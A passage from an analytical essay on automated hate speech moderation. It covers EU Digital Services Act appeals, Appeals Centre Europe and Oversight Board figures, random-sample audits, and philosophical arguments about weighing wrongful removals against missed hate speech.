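The formula shows what follows from a judgement about how harmful each kind of error is, but not who is entitled to make that judgement. The legal scholars Elkin-Koren and Perel, in *Speech Contestation by Design*, argue that automated moderation replaces public argument with optimisation. When a court interprets a law on speech, it gives reasons, lawyers argue both sides and another court may disagree. Voters can also press their representatives to change the law. An automated system applies one trade-off to every post until someone changes it, and the public sees only the results.

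Elkin-Koren and Perel's main example is Manny Marotta, a history graduate who described the events of 1921 as if they were current news. Instagram automatically removed his post about Hitler's election as Nazi leader and rejected his appeal. Elkin-Koren and Perel think the removal was probably a mistake, but they also object that it bypassed the public discussion a court case would have led to. That discussion would have covered how to weigh the educational value of such a post against the risk of spreading propaganda, and other people could have used it to challenge the rule.

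Some proposals would build disagreement into the technology. One, modelled on adversarial trials, would use "contesting algorithms" to challenge the platform's decisions. Another, modelled on the separation of powers, would separate functions that platforms now combine. A company writes the rule, judges the post and carries out the penalty, often with systems that also serve its advertising business.

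Douek is more willing to accept decisions based on probability, because she thinks the only alternatives are to limit speech severely or to let everything through. But she wants companies to be much more open about their error rates and their reasons. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking* (2022), she argues that regulators should focus on the decisions companies make before any particular case arises, which would include the choice of threshold.

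Publishing a threshold could even make public debate easier. Judges rarely say how many wrongful convictions they would accept to prevent one wrongful acquittal, but a platform that published a calibrated threshold of 0.9 would be admitting that it considers a wrongful removal nine times as bad as failing to remove hate speech. Users and legislators could then argue for a different number. Publication might help some people evade the detector, and it would not fully answer Elkin-Koren and Perel's objection, since everyone on the platform would still be subject to the same trade-off.

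## Can appeals put wrongful removals right?

People whose posts are wrongly deleted can appeal to get them back. In the EU, the DSA provides a four-stage route for demoted posts as well as deleted ones.

### An appeal, step by step

Suppose the Roma man who quoted a shopkeeper's slur lives in Slovakia, and a detector deletes his post.

1. **Statement of reasons.** Under Article 17, the platform must tell him what it did, which law or rule it relied on, whether it used automated tools and how he can challenge the decision.
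2. **Internal complaint.** Article 20 gives him at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the outcome, and the platform may not decide his complaint solely by automated means.
3. **Out-of-court dispute body.** Under Article 21, he can then go to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. There are eleven, and all are currently free to users, according to Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*. The platform must engage in good faith but does not have to follow the decision.
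4. **Court.** He can sue at any stage, and a court can order the platform to restore the post. Few people would go to that expense over a single post.

Someone who reported a post that the platform left up can appeal in the same way. Under the DSA, leaving a post up is therefore a decision that people can contest, which is close to how defenders of removal see it.

Article 20 may protect users less than it seems. A company could arguably comply by having an employee approve a language model's recommendations, and an employee with hundreds of cases to review may accept any explanation that sounds reasonable.

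The dispute bodies also apply different standards. Appeals Centre Europe, based in Dublin, checks decisions against the platform's own rules, including any exceptions based on human rights. It does not rule on whether a post is illegal. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026) opened in September to hear disputes about illegal content. If the Roma man's post was lawful but broke the platform's rules, he is unlikely to get it back through Appeals Centre Europe.

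### The Oversight Board

Users of Facebook, Instagram and Threads can also appeal to the Oversight Board once Meta has rejected their complaint. According to the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Board has 20 members, its decisions on individual posts bind Meta, and Meta must respond to its policy recommendations. By the end of 2025, Meta had responded to 326 recommendations, according to its *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, though a response can be a refusal.

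The Board chooses which cases to hear. It announces a case, takes public comments for up to 14 days, deliberates and publishes a decision, to which Meta publicly responds. The Oversight Board's *Public Comments Portal* lists only eight cases or groups of cases from the first half of 2026. One concerned a fake AI-generated video of a British politician talking about immigration. The Board announced the case in May and had ruled by late September that Meta should remove the video because it contained hate speech against refugees (Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (2026)). Because it hears so few cases, the Board can do more by changing a rule than by correcting individual mistakes.

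In October 2026 the Oversight Board opened a consultation on moderation by language models. It asked when systems should pass a post to a person, how appeals should work and how outsiders could test and audit the models. The Board has had early, confidential access to Meta's new system and plans to publish guidance for the whole industry.

The Oversight Board's co-chairs had already called for Meta to publish its test results and for regular audits of how the models perform in practice, with people correcting and retraining them (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*). CyberWell, a non-profit that campaigns against antisemitism, described in a comment to the Board an Instagram video that used a juice box emoji to mean Jews, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". A reviewer who didn't know the code could easily reject a valid complaint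 about such a post.

### What Appeals Centre Europe has found

Appeals Centre Europe found platforms wrong in 1,714 cases and right in another 1,193 in the year to March 2026, an overturn rate of 59%, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). Glismann (2026), in *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren* for the German news site netzpolitik.org, reported the first figure as more than 1,700.

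The Centre's staff saw the content only in these cases. In 7,378 others, the platform sent nothing and the Centre ruled for the user by default. Counting those default rulings would raise the overturn rate to 88%, but a platform's failure to cooperate doesn't show that its decision was wrong.

| Type of dispute | Cases reviewed | Platform found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reported hate speech left up | 1,433 | 70% |
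| Posts removed as hate speech | 77 | 45% |
| All content left up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| All content removed | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| Account suspensions | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

The Centre overturned 1,006 hate speech decisions because the platform had failed to remove a post, and only 35 because it had wrongly removed one. Neither critics nor defenders of moderation can dismiss the figure that counts against them. Although there were far fewer wrongful removals, the platforms lost almost half of the removal cases. But the cases were not a random sample, so the figures don't show how often platforms make each kind of mistake.

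Three organisations that monitor hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of the reviewed disputes about content left up. They could look for the clearest violations and submit them in bulk. The Slovak group, digiQ, won 84% of its cases, mostly about posts in Slovak that filters had missed or platforms had never assessed. Its win rate is good evidence of a gap in Slovak moderation, but a poor guide to the average decision to leave a post up.

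The Centre can review a post that is still online by following the user's link, but if the platform has deleted the post, it depends on the platform to provide it. About two-thirds of the Centre's decisions on removed content were default rulings, compared with about one-third for content left up. The system therefore works better for people who want a post removed than for those who want one restored.

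In the latest period covered, October 2025 to September 2026, the Centre received 43,000 disputes and its overturn rate rose to 74% (Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026)). The rise does not necessarily mean that platforms had become worse at judging hate speech, because scams had become the largest category of eligible disputes in the second half of that period. The Centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 scam cases, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). If the rate for everything else had stayed at 59%, scams would have had to make up about 56% of reviewed cases to account for the whole rise.

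### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

People with a good case are probably more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts and 10,000 of the removals are wrong, an error rate of 10%. If users appeal 5% of the wrongful removals and win 80% of those 500 appeals, the platform restores 400 posts.

The overturn rate also depends on how many people appeal against correct removals. For simplicity, assume that they all lose.

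| Appeals against wrong removals | Appeals against correct removals | Posts restored | Overturn rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100 | 400 | 67% |
| 500 | 900 | 400 | 29% |
| 500 | 4,500 | 400 | 8% |

The platform made the same 10,000 mistakes in every row. A platform can therefore have a high overturn rate and a low error rate, and it can reduce its overturn rate by encouraging hopeless appeals.

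In this example, appeals correct only 4% of wrongful removals. Better reviewers would barely help, because even if every author who appealed a wrongful removal won, only 500 posts would be restored. Doubling the share of authors who appeal wrongful removals would restore 800. If the platform instead raised the removal threshold enough to halve its wrongful removals, 5,000 fewer authors would need to appeal, but more hateful posts would stay up.

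The percentages are invented, but the 4% could be too high for an out-of-court body, because a decision in the user's favour doesn't guarantee that the platform will restore the post. If platforms followed one in ten of the 400 favourable decisions, they would restore 40 posts.

Appeals Centre Europe has had trouble getting platforms to carry out its decisions on hate speech they left up. It sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on disputes from the three monitoring organisations and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. It had also reviewed 20 cases about racist abuse on Instagram around a Liverpool football match, many of them comments comparing Black players to monkeys. It ruled for the complainant in all 20, but several of the posts stayed up.

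### Delay, effort and who appeals

The Centre took an average of 65 days to decide a dispute in the year to March 2026, though it has since cut its turnaround time by two weeks. A post about a protest is of little use to its author two months later, and most people who were going to see a hateful post will have seen it by then.

A late decision can still help a user's account. In March 2025 a Romanian user disputed a TikTok suspension for hate speech. The Centre received the post in May and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok followed the Centre's recommendation to restore the post and remove the strike against the account. Most suspended users never get such a review. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over suspended accounts.

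Google has been even less forthcoming. In the year to September 2026, the Centre asked it for more than 850 items and received two. YouTube, which Google owns, also says that comments fall outside the DSA. In the German sample collected by The Future of Free Speech, 11% of YouTube comments disappeared, so YouTube's position could leave many people unable to appeal to an outside body.

A user also has to know that the dispute bodies exist. TikTok told a network of these bodies that it expected to improve the information it gives users by the end of 2025, but did not answer when they followed up that December. The Centre's forms are available in seven languages, but not in Slovak or Romanian. An organisation with paid staff can deal with these obstacles much more easily than someone who has had one post removed.

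The European Commission has got Meta to agree to simplify some of the earlier stages. Facebook and Instagram users previously needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the tool for reporting illegal content, and Meta has promised to reduce that to two, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta's commitments, which also cover internal complaints, became legally binding on 30 November 2026, and Meta has four months to carry them out (European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). The Commission opened its case in April 2024, almost three years before the changes are due.

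Fees create another difficulty. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the fees, which the platform pays whether it wins or loses, reward dispute bodies for quantity instead of quality, and they call for research into the effects of the fee structure. A body that depends on fees might also be tempted to attract users by ruling in their favour. The *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, carried out externally for the European Commission, lists fees among five problem areas, along with eligibility, the exchange of case information, telling users about the bodies and carrying out their decisions.

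### Who will hear the appeals?

As Meta replaces most of its human review with AI, it may have fewer people to hear complaints. Article 20 of the DSA limits how far Meta can automate complaint handling in the EU, but it does not protect users elsewhere. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) notes that many of the moderators at risk of losing their jobs helped train the systems replacing them.

An appeal is most useful when the second reviewer is likely to catch what the first one missed. If a language model removed the Roma man's post because it mistook a quotation for an insult, the same model may well repeat the mistake when he appeals. A person who knows how Roma users talk about discrimination would be a better check. A different model might also help, particularly if it could read the author's explanation.

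Meta's models also learned partly from human decisions on appeals. If a company lets its models decide appeals and then trains new models on those decisions, it could reinforce the old models' errors.

### What audits can find

Overturned decisions can help people other than the user who appealed. If 30 of the 40 successful appeals in a month concern posts that quote abuse, staff know that the detector needs an exception for quotation. But appeals don't reveal mistakes that nobody contests, so a platform also needs to check a random sample of its removals.

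Suppose people recheck 1,000 of the 100,000 removals, chosen at random, and find 100 mistakes. The platform can estimate its error rate at 10%, with a margin of about two percentage points either way. It can also see where the mistakes are:

| Detector's score | Removals checked | Mistakes found | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.92 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Above 0.92 | 900 | 60 | 7% |

If the sample is representative, raising the threshold to 0.92 would prevent the removal of about 4,000 legitimate posts, ten times as many as the appeals restored, but it would also leave up about 6,000 hateful ones. A platform should make this change if it considers removing a legitimate post nine times as bad as leaving up a hateful one, but not if it considers them equally bad.

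Checking only removals would miss the hateful posts the platform left up. If one post in a thousand is hateful, a random sample of 1,000 would contain only about one hateful post, so auditors should check more of the posts that scored just below the removal threshold.

An example from EFF shows why published audits are needed. Documents leaked by former Meta employee Frances Haugen indicated that software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic posts 77% of the time. The example concerns terrorism rules, not hate speech, but a company-wide average could hide a similar failure in any policy or language.

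An audit could also reveal whether a rule is being applied to more kinds of posts over time. An auditor could collect 1,000 posts that harshly criticise immigration policy, religious institutions or the police without attacking a protected group, keep them secret from the platform's developers, and run them through the detector every three months. If the detector flagged 20 at first and 90 a year later, something would have changed, even if the company's published policy had not. Reading the extra 70 posts would help show whether the detector had become less accurate or staff had broadened the rule. This would give critics the kind of evidence they now lack for a domino effect.

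The largest platforms' yearly risk assessments under the DSA already come with outside audits. But *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) calls the resulting documents "legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand", and Scott and Jahangir built an AI tool to search them. A short table of error rates by policy and language would be more useful to most readers.

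### What EFF asked for in 2020 and 2026

The title of York and McSherry's (2020) post, *Automated Moderation Must be Temporary, Transparent and Easily Appealable*, contains EFF's three original demands. In July 2026, York and McSherry published eight recommendations for a world where automation is permanent.

| 2020 | 2026 | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary | Automation should help human moderators, not replace them | Unmet at Meta, which is replacing most human review |
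| Transparent | Companies should disclose how they use automation, audit it for bias, check their vendors and publish human rights assessments | Partly met in the EU through the DSA's notices, risk assessments and audits |
| Easily appealable | Human moderators should decide appeals promptly, and users should be able to explain the context | Partly met in the EU, where a complaint cannot be decided by software alone |
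| – | Lawmakers should not mandate automation or dictate design choices to favour or disfavour particular expression | Unmet in the few countries that require Meta to apply legal restrictions automatically |

The DSA has done the most to meet these demands, but it falls short. EFF wants people to decide appeals, whereas Article 20 only prevents platforms from leaving the decision entirely to software. People do decide the Oversight Board's cases, but the Board chooses only a few. EFF concludes that many of the safeguards campaigners called for are still not fully in place.

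EFF's last two demands could also conflict with the others. A law requiring platforms to hide suspected threats within minutes would effectively mandate automation. A law requiring human review of every removal would dictate a design choice, though without favouring a particular opinion.

### Do appeals stop the dominoes?

Appeals mainly address the complaint that detectors make mistakes. A reviewer at Appeals Centre Europe checks whether the platform applied its policy correctly. If the platform broadened its hate speech policy to cover harsh criticism of immigration, the reviewer would normally have to uphold its removal unless a human rights exception applied. The overturn rate could fall as the rule spread, because removals that used to be mistakes would now comply with the policy.

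The Oversight Board can object to the rule itself, but Meta can reject its recommendations. A court has more power, although it may have no legal basis to stop a private company from adopting a strict policy.

Appeals could themselves create a slippery slope. Unlike a platform, an appeals body that gives reasons and tries to treat similar cases alike may feel bound by its earlier rulings. It could then extend a rule one borderline case at a time. Appeals Centre Europe limits this risk by deciding individual disputes without making general policy observations. The Oversight Board makes general recommendations, but it publishes its reasoning, so critics can see when it extends a rule and argue against it.

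Successful appeals reduce the immediate harm of removing hateful posts by machine, but do little to reduce the probability that suppression will spread. Audits could do more to prevent that spread, provided that someone who sees a rule spreading has the power and the will to stop it. A regulator might restrain a company, but would be much less likely to restrain the government that appointed it.

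## How should the two risks be weighed?

Better thresholds, appeals and audits can reduce mistakes, but automated systems will still remove some harmless posts and leave some hateful ones up. Deciding which of these mistakes to accept is partly a moral question, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about it.

### Protecting nearly all speech

The legal theorist Eric Heinze argues that a state that punishes people for hateful opinions is not fully democratic. As Greene and Simpson (2017) explain in *Tolerating Hate in the Name of Democracy*, most defenders of free speech call it a right, which courts balance against other rights, while Heinze considers it part of what makes a state a democracy, more basic even than voting. In his view, a government may ban cannabis production, for example, as long as citizens remain free to argue for legalising it. By the same reasoning, it may ban discrimination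 against Muslims but not the opinion that such discrimination should be legal.

Heinze applies this only to "longstanding, stable, and prosperous democracies", which he identifies using an index that listed 25 full democracies in 2013. He thinks these countries have the institutions and money to protect minorities without banning opinions, and he would still let them punish hate speech that harasses a particular person. His theory lets weaker states restrict hate speech for the sake of security, although bans are most dangerous there. Heinze (2025) himself warns in *How We Should—And Shouldn’t—Ban Extremist Speech* that governments abuse labels such as "extremist" more the further a country is from this democratic ideal.

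In 2016 Heinze argued that nobody had traced specific harms to hatred in general public debate by normal statistical standards, although he did not conclude that it was harmless. The studies of Facebook outages and NetzDG have since weakened that claim. Greene and Simpson object that, on Heinze's view, a government must tell targets of hate speech that upholding democracy matters more than relieving their suffering. Heinze can reply that the government must also oppose prejudice and protect people from violence and discrimination. This is a serious commitment, but it does little for people whose local officials ignore it.

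Heinze's theory concerns punishment by the state, so it also gives critics of platform moderation less support than they might expect. In his 2025 essay for the UK's Commission for Countering Extremism, he defends extreme opinions expressed in general terms to live, general audiences, but accepts that the much greater risks of online platforms justify democratic controls.

Nadine Strossen's case against bans is more practical. The writer Jonathan Rauch summarises it by comparing a ban on hate speech to fighting global warming by banning thermometers. The comparison assumes that hateful posts only reveal hostility, but there is evidence that social media also amplifies hostility where it is already common. The comparison also leaves out the distress of someone who receives a slur. Strossen prefers counterspeech, which has so far had small effects in trials. Wilson and Land (2020) argue in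 *Hate Speech on Social Media* that platforms have already settled the American debate in practice by choosing to prohibit hate speech.

### A duty to moderate

The political theorist Howard, in *Should we ban dangerous speech?*, begins with speakers' duties instead of their rights. He thinks people obviously have a moral duty not to preach hatred or violence. Enforcing that duty by law may still be unwise, because a government could misjudge what is dangerous or abuse its power. Someone can oppose a ban for this reason without believing in a moral right to preach hatred. The domino-effect objection is of this kind, since it concerns what companies and governments may do later. It does not show that deleting a slur wrongs the person who posted it.

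In a later article, *The Ethics of Social Media*, Howard (2024) extends the argument to companies. A platform that knows about a dangerous post and can easily delete it resembles a passer-by who can easily save someone from drowning. But passers-by don't have to hire lifeguards, so this duty covers little more than posts that users report. To justify searching for hateful posts, Howard argues that platforms can be complicit in them. A company that refuses to light its car park contributes to the crimes that predictably happen there. Similarly, a platform provides the space where people predictably abuse others, and it contributes more if its algorithm shows the abuse to a larger audience.

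Many people think that doing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. A platform might therefore consider a wrongful removal much worse than a missed violation, because it carries out the removal itself. If Howard is right, a platform that recommends a hateful post has also contributed to harm, so the two mistakes are closer in seriousness, which affects the choice of threshold.

Howard requires only reasonable steps, and what is reasonable depends partly on how much those steps harm the public. Closing every car park would end car park crime, but nobody thinks companies have to do that. Wrongful removals also harm the public, although Howard leaves bias in automated moderation for later work. In the earlier example of a platform with 10 million posts a day, the lower threshold produced about 12 wrongful removals for each correct one. A security guard who ejected 12 innocent drivers for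 every thief would not be taking reasonable steps. Platforms can therefore have a duty to act on hateful posts without being obliged to let an inaccurate detector delete them.

The philosopher Matthew Kramer objects that large platforms have become public forums and must be as neutral between viewpoints as the state must be. Howard replies that platforms, which unlike the state cannot imprison people, already remove spam and pornography. The law largely protects both, yet he notes that hardly anyone considers their removal a violation of free speech.

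More controversially, Howard thinks officials can legitimately press companies to remove speech that the state should not ban, much as they can encourage people to vote. This could lead to the censorship creep that Citron describes, because a company that expects new legislation may treat encouragement as a threat.

### When both sides appeal to free speech

Like West, the philosopher Dietrich thinks that removing hateful posts can protect speech as well as restrict it (*AI-based removal of hate speech from digital social networks*, 2024). He points out that freedom of expression includes hearing other people's views. When abuse drives a Muslim woman off a platform, she loses the chance to speak and other users lose the chance to hear her.

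Suppose a detector would remove 1,000 hateful posts and 500 harmless ones. If leaving the hateful posts up would make 100 people withdraw, each of whom would have written 20 posts, the platform would lose 2,000 posts by doing nothing and 1,500 by using the detector. Nobody knows how many people would actually withdraw, and if it were only 20, the platform would lose just 400 posts by doing nothing.

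A detector can also protect some people's speech better than others'. Dietrich imagines two hostile groups that insult each other in different code words. If the training data contains mostly one group's code, the detector will delete that group's insults and miss the other's. The group whose insults are deleted then faces more abuse, and its members have good reason to think the rules are unfair.

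The silencing argument alone could justify removing far too much. Dietrich notes that people may also keep quiet if their opinions are likely to provoke hostility. An opponent of immigration, for example, might say nothing because he expects others to call him a racist. If silencing were a sufficient reason for removal, a platform could delete posts that call him one. Defenders need another reason to single out attacks on group characteristics, such as Waldron's argument about equal standing.

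Removal can also silence people, so Bao and Liu say that detection and appeals must distinguish toxicity from disagreement. In *Moderating Without Censuring*, Schwarz and Jiménez-Durán are more optimistic about Germany. They take the growth in users after NetzDG as a sign that the law brought more voices into online discussion. They also call for research on long-term self-censorship and for safeguards against governments that use moderation for political suppression.

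### Is monitoring after the fact enough?

Dietrich defends automated removal but concedes a good deal to its critics. He makes three claims:

1. Deletion by AI is a high-risk use of the technology, and the EU's AI Act should regulate it as one.
2. The only feasible form of human oversight is to check the system's overall performance after it has made its decisions.
3. Automated removal is legitimate under such oversight, even though some speakers will remain unprotected.

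The AI Act imposes strict duties on systems in eight listed areas, and hate speech moderation is not among them. Dietrich argues that it should be, because both wrongful removals and missed hate speech threaten freedom of expression. Adding it to the list would overlap with the DSA, but would also require providers to show, before a system goes into use, that people can effectively oversee it.

His second claim rests on the weaknesses of three alternatives. People cannot recheck millions of deletions a day, and tired reviewers tend to approve whatever the AI decided. Sending only the hard cases to people requires the AI to identify them, but the missing context that makes it misjudge a post can also keep it from flagging the post as hard. A quoted slur that scores 0.98, for example, would never reach a reviewer. Appeals work only if most people don't use them, and members of disadvantaged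 groups may be less likely to appeal. The Oversight Board received about 20,000 cases when it began work in October 2020 and accepted six in its first three months.

Dietrich therefore wants the law to require regular checks by independent experts, using appeals and a random sample of deleted posts. The company would then have to correct the system, for example by retraining it on posts from groups whose posts it often misclassifies.

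The audits Dietrich proposes are not the only feasible form of oversight. Tonneau and colleagues' cost estimates suggest that a large platform could afford human review of the hateful posts likely to attract the most engagement. The DSA also lets users in the EU file complaints that platforms cannot decide by software alone. But neither measure helps someone who never appeals after the detector confidently misjudges their post, so the audits would still be valuable.

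Dietrich argues that removal is legitimate despite these gaps because the alternatives, shutting platforms down or letting hate speech spread, are worse. He adds that mistakes usually affect people occasionally and arbitrarily, whereas traditional censorship bans a particular speaker or opinion. This second argument is less convincing, because detectors have made more mistakes about some groups than others. Dietrich accepts that systematic bias resembles censorship and expects monitoring to correct it, but a Roma man whose posts keep being removed until the next audit will still have missed months of discussion.

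Dietrich also recommends milder measures such as downranking, which platforms often hide from the post's author. *The Democratic Perils of Hidden Moderation* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, argues that ending this secrecy should not be very expensive, because moderation staff can typically already see the history of actions against a post.

Dietrich ultimately relies on the claim that platforms create more opportunities for speech than their mistakes take away. This will not satisfy someone who believes that a right protects each person separately. The Roma man can reasonably ask why he should lose his posts so that other people can have a better discussion.

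### The two sides answer each other

In a 2018 exchange in the online journal Cato Unbound, the two sides responded to each other's evidence. Mchangama argued in the lead essay, *How Censorship Crosses Borders*, that free speech tends to reduce violence. He and the political scientist Rasmus Fonnesbaek Andersen had compared most countries with at least a million people and found that stronger protection for expression generally went with less social conflict, except in the most closed societies. One possible reason is that people who can voice a grievance are less likely to fight over it.

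Waldron replied that nearly all advanced democracies have hate speech laws, and asked how the study had classified them. Britain, for instance, bans stirring up religious hatred but expressly protects ridicule of religion. Countries also start with different levels of racial hostility. He argued that judging Britain's law would require estimating how much conflict Britain would have had without it.

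Mchangama answered that the study measured freedom of expression in general and had not isolated hate speech laws. The study is therefore weak evidence against a narrow ban, because a country could have such a ban and still score well. But he also asked why Waldron had not applied the same tough questions to his own claims about the harm of hate speech, which was a fair challenge in 2018. The later research on NetzDG came closer to the comparison Waldron wanted, and its results modestly favour him.

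Anthony Leaker, another contributor, argued that people invoke free speech to shield racism from criticism. Mchangama replied that if societies abandoned the principle, whoever won the next election would decide what to ban. He imagined southern US states prosecuting Black Lives Matter activists and a Dutch government banning the Quran.

He also recalled Frederick Douglass, the abolitionist and former slave, who wrote a famous defence of free speech after opponents violently disrupted a meeting in Boston in 1860. This example supports both sides. Douglass thought free speech would destroy slavery, but a hostile crowd, not a government censor, silenced him in Boston.

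Rauch was more concerned about who would enforce the rules. Hate speech laws worried him a little under Emmanuel Macron and much more under Viktor Orbán. He also described how Facebook suspended Chuck Hobbs, an African American lawyer, for a post about British colonialism and racism that included a photo of Prince Harry in a Nazi costume. Facebook lifted the suspension after Strossen, Rauch and others objected. Rauch guessed that it would not have done so if it had faced a fine for leaving hate speech up. A law that fines companies for missed hate speech but not for wrongful removals gives them a reason to lower their thresholds for removing posts.

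### Who has to prove their case?

Few people on either side could meet the standard of evidence they demand from the other. If the evidence is inconclusive, the side without the burden of proof wins by default.

Human rights law generally requires whoever restricts speech to justify doing so. But Howard (2019) asks whether a proper commitment to free expression protects hate speech at all. If it doesn't, removing a hateful post needs less justification. Harmless posts would still be fully protected, so a platform would have to justify using a detector that also removes some of them.

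Precaution means guarding against a serious harm before anyone can prove it will happen. Critics can use it to argue against building a system that a future government might abuse, since the loss could be large and hard to reverse. Defenders can use it to argue for removing posts that might contribute to an arson attack, and can add that some of the harm is already happening. Reducing one risk can increase the other, so precaution alone cannot settle the dispute.

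The risk of B, the suppression that critics fear, matters much less if B could be reversed. In the earlier example, removing hateful posts had a benefit of 10, B would do harm of 500, and removal was not worthwhile if it raised B's probability by four percentage points. Suppose the 500 represents harm of 50 a year for ten years. If courts or voters reversed B after two years, the total harm would be only 100. The same four-point rise would then add an expected harm of 4 instead of 20, so removal would be worthwhile.

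France and Malaysia reversed laws on online content fairly quickly, whereas Russia has continued its prosecutions. One likely reason is that people in Russia have much less freedom to campaign against the government's restrictions. Heinze's cannabis example suggests that a hate speech policy should always leave people free to criticise the policy and those who enforce it. Suppression is much harder to reverse once it covers that criticism.

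Hate speech can also do irreversible harm. Nobody can undo a death in an arson attack, and a councillor who resigns because of abuse may never return to politics. A removal policy is easier to undo, because a platform can try it for a year and then drop it. But the software and trained staff would remain, and another owner or government could use them.

### Applying the human rights test

Dias (2022), in *Tackling Online Hate Speech through Content Moderation*, applies the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights to platforms. Article 19 of the treaty allows a restriction on expression only if it passes a three-part test:

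- **Legality:** the rule must be public and clear enough for people to know what it forbids.
- **Legitimate aim:** the restriction must serve a purpose that the treaty recognises, such as protecting other people's rights or public order.
- **Necessity and proportionality:** the restriction must help achieve that aim, no milder measure may be sufficient, and the damage to expression must not be excessive.

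The treaty binds states, and lawyers disagree about how far similar duties extend to companies. Verfassungsblog (2018) argues that German constitutional law indirectly requires social networks to protect expression. It cites a ruling that extended freedom of assembly to Frankfurt Airport, a privatised space open to the public. A platform that voluntarily adopted the three-part test might fail its legality requirement, because users cannot easily know what is forbidden if the company keeps its thresholds secret and can change its rules at any time.

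The Rabat Plan of Action adds six factors for deciding whether speech is serious enough to be a crime. In the first of three invented posts, a well-known activist urges followers to attack the residents of a Roma hostel that evening. In the second, a man jokes that Roma people steal. In the third, a Roma woman greets her friends with a slur that others use against Roma people.

| Factor | Call to attack | Demeaning joke | Reclaimed slur | What a detector can assess |
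|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Riot nearby the night before | No particular tension | Chat between friends | Only what the platform gives it, such as earlier messages or news |
| Speaker | Influential local activist | Man with no public role | Member of the group | Follower count, but not local influence |
| Intent | To cause an attack | Probably to amuse | To be friendly | Only clues in the words and the account's history |
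| Content and form | Names a target and a time | Repeats a stereotype | Contains a slur | Usually the easiest factor to assess |
| Reach | 40,000 followers | 150 followers | 12 friends | Views so far, from platform data |
| Likelihood of harm | High | Low | Almost none | A rough guess at best |

The call to attack meets all six parts of the test. Deleting it also passes the three-part test, because a warning label or a reply would not protect the residents in time.

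The joke should not be a crime under the Rabat test. A platform might still have grounds to act, because losing a post is much less serious than a criminal conviction. But deletion is unnecessary if downranking the joke or showing its author a prompt before publication would prevent most of the harm. The answer could change if 1,000 people posted the joke under a Roma politician's photographs. A detector that scored each comment separately would not distinguish this from a single post.

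Deleting the woman's greeting would serve no legitimate aim, because it would protect nobody. Yet a detector might rate it as more hateful than the joke, because the joke contains no slur. To recognise the greeting as friendly, a system might have to infer that she is Roma. If the platform stored that inference, it would hold a sensitive record about a member of a persecuted minority. It would be safer to rely on the surrounding conversation or ask a reviewer who knows how the word is used.

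A detector is better at finding posts that may call for violence than at deciding whether they are incitement. This is a good reason to hide suspected threats only until a person has checked them.

### Should platforms just follow the law?

Müller and Schwarz propose that governments base moderation on existing law. This would create no new restrictions on speech, which would help answer the charge of digital censorship. Müller and Schwarz also want clear, narrow rules. These would limit compliance costs, which can protect large companies from smaller competitors when they are high.

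Removing only illegal speech would also limit the domino effect. A company could not quietly add harsh criticism of immigration to its list of forbidden content, because a legislature would first have to ban it in public. However, it would still be difficult to detect illegal speech automatically when the law depends on the speaker's intent.

*New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* criticises this kind of approach for doing too little, arguing that bans on narrow categories of content are poorly suited to large networks run by algorithms. Civil society organisations interviewed for the paper thought NetzDG had done little to reduce hate speech or make it less visible. Their view is compatible with the studies of German Twitter, since users might well not notice a 5% fall in toxicity.

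Existing law may also be too broad, as Mchangama and Kosseff argue about Europe. In his Cato essay, Mchangama cites a British man convicted over a joke video of a dog he had taught to give a Nazi salute. He also says British police detained and questioned more than 3,300 people in 2017 over "grossly offensive" comments on social media. In Russia, a platform that followed Article 282 would have to delete far more political criticism.

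Automation could make a broad law much more restrictive. Police can investigate only a small share of the posts that might break it, but a detector could apply it to every post. Platforms could choose to follow only laws that pass the three-part human rights test, but someone would have to decide which laws pass, and the governments with the worst laws would probably be the least willing to accept the decision.
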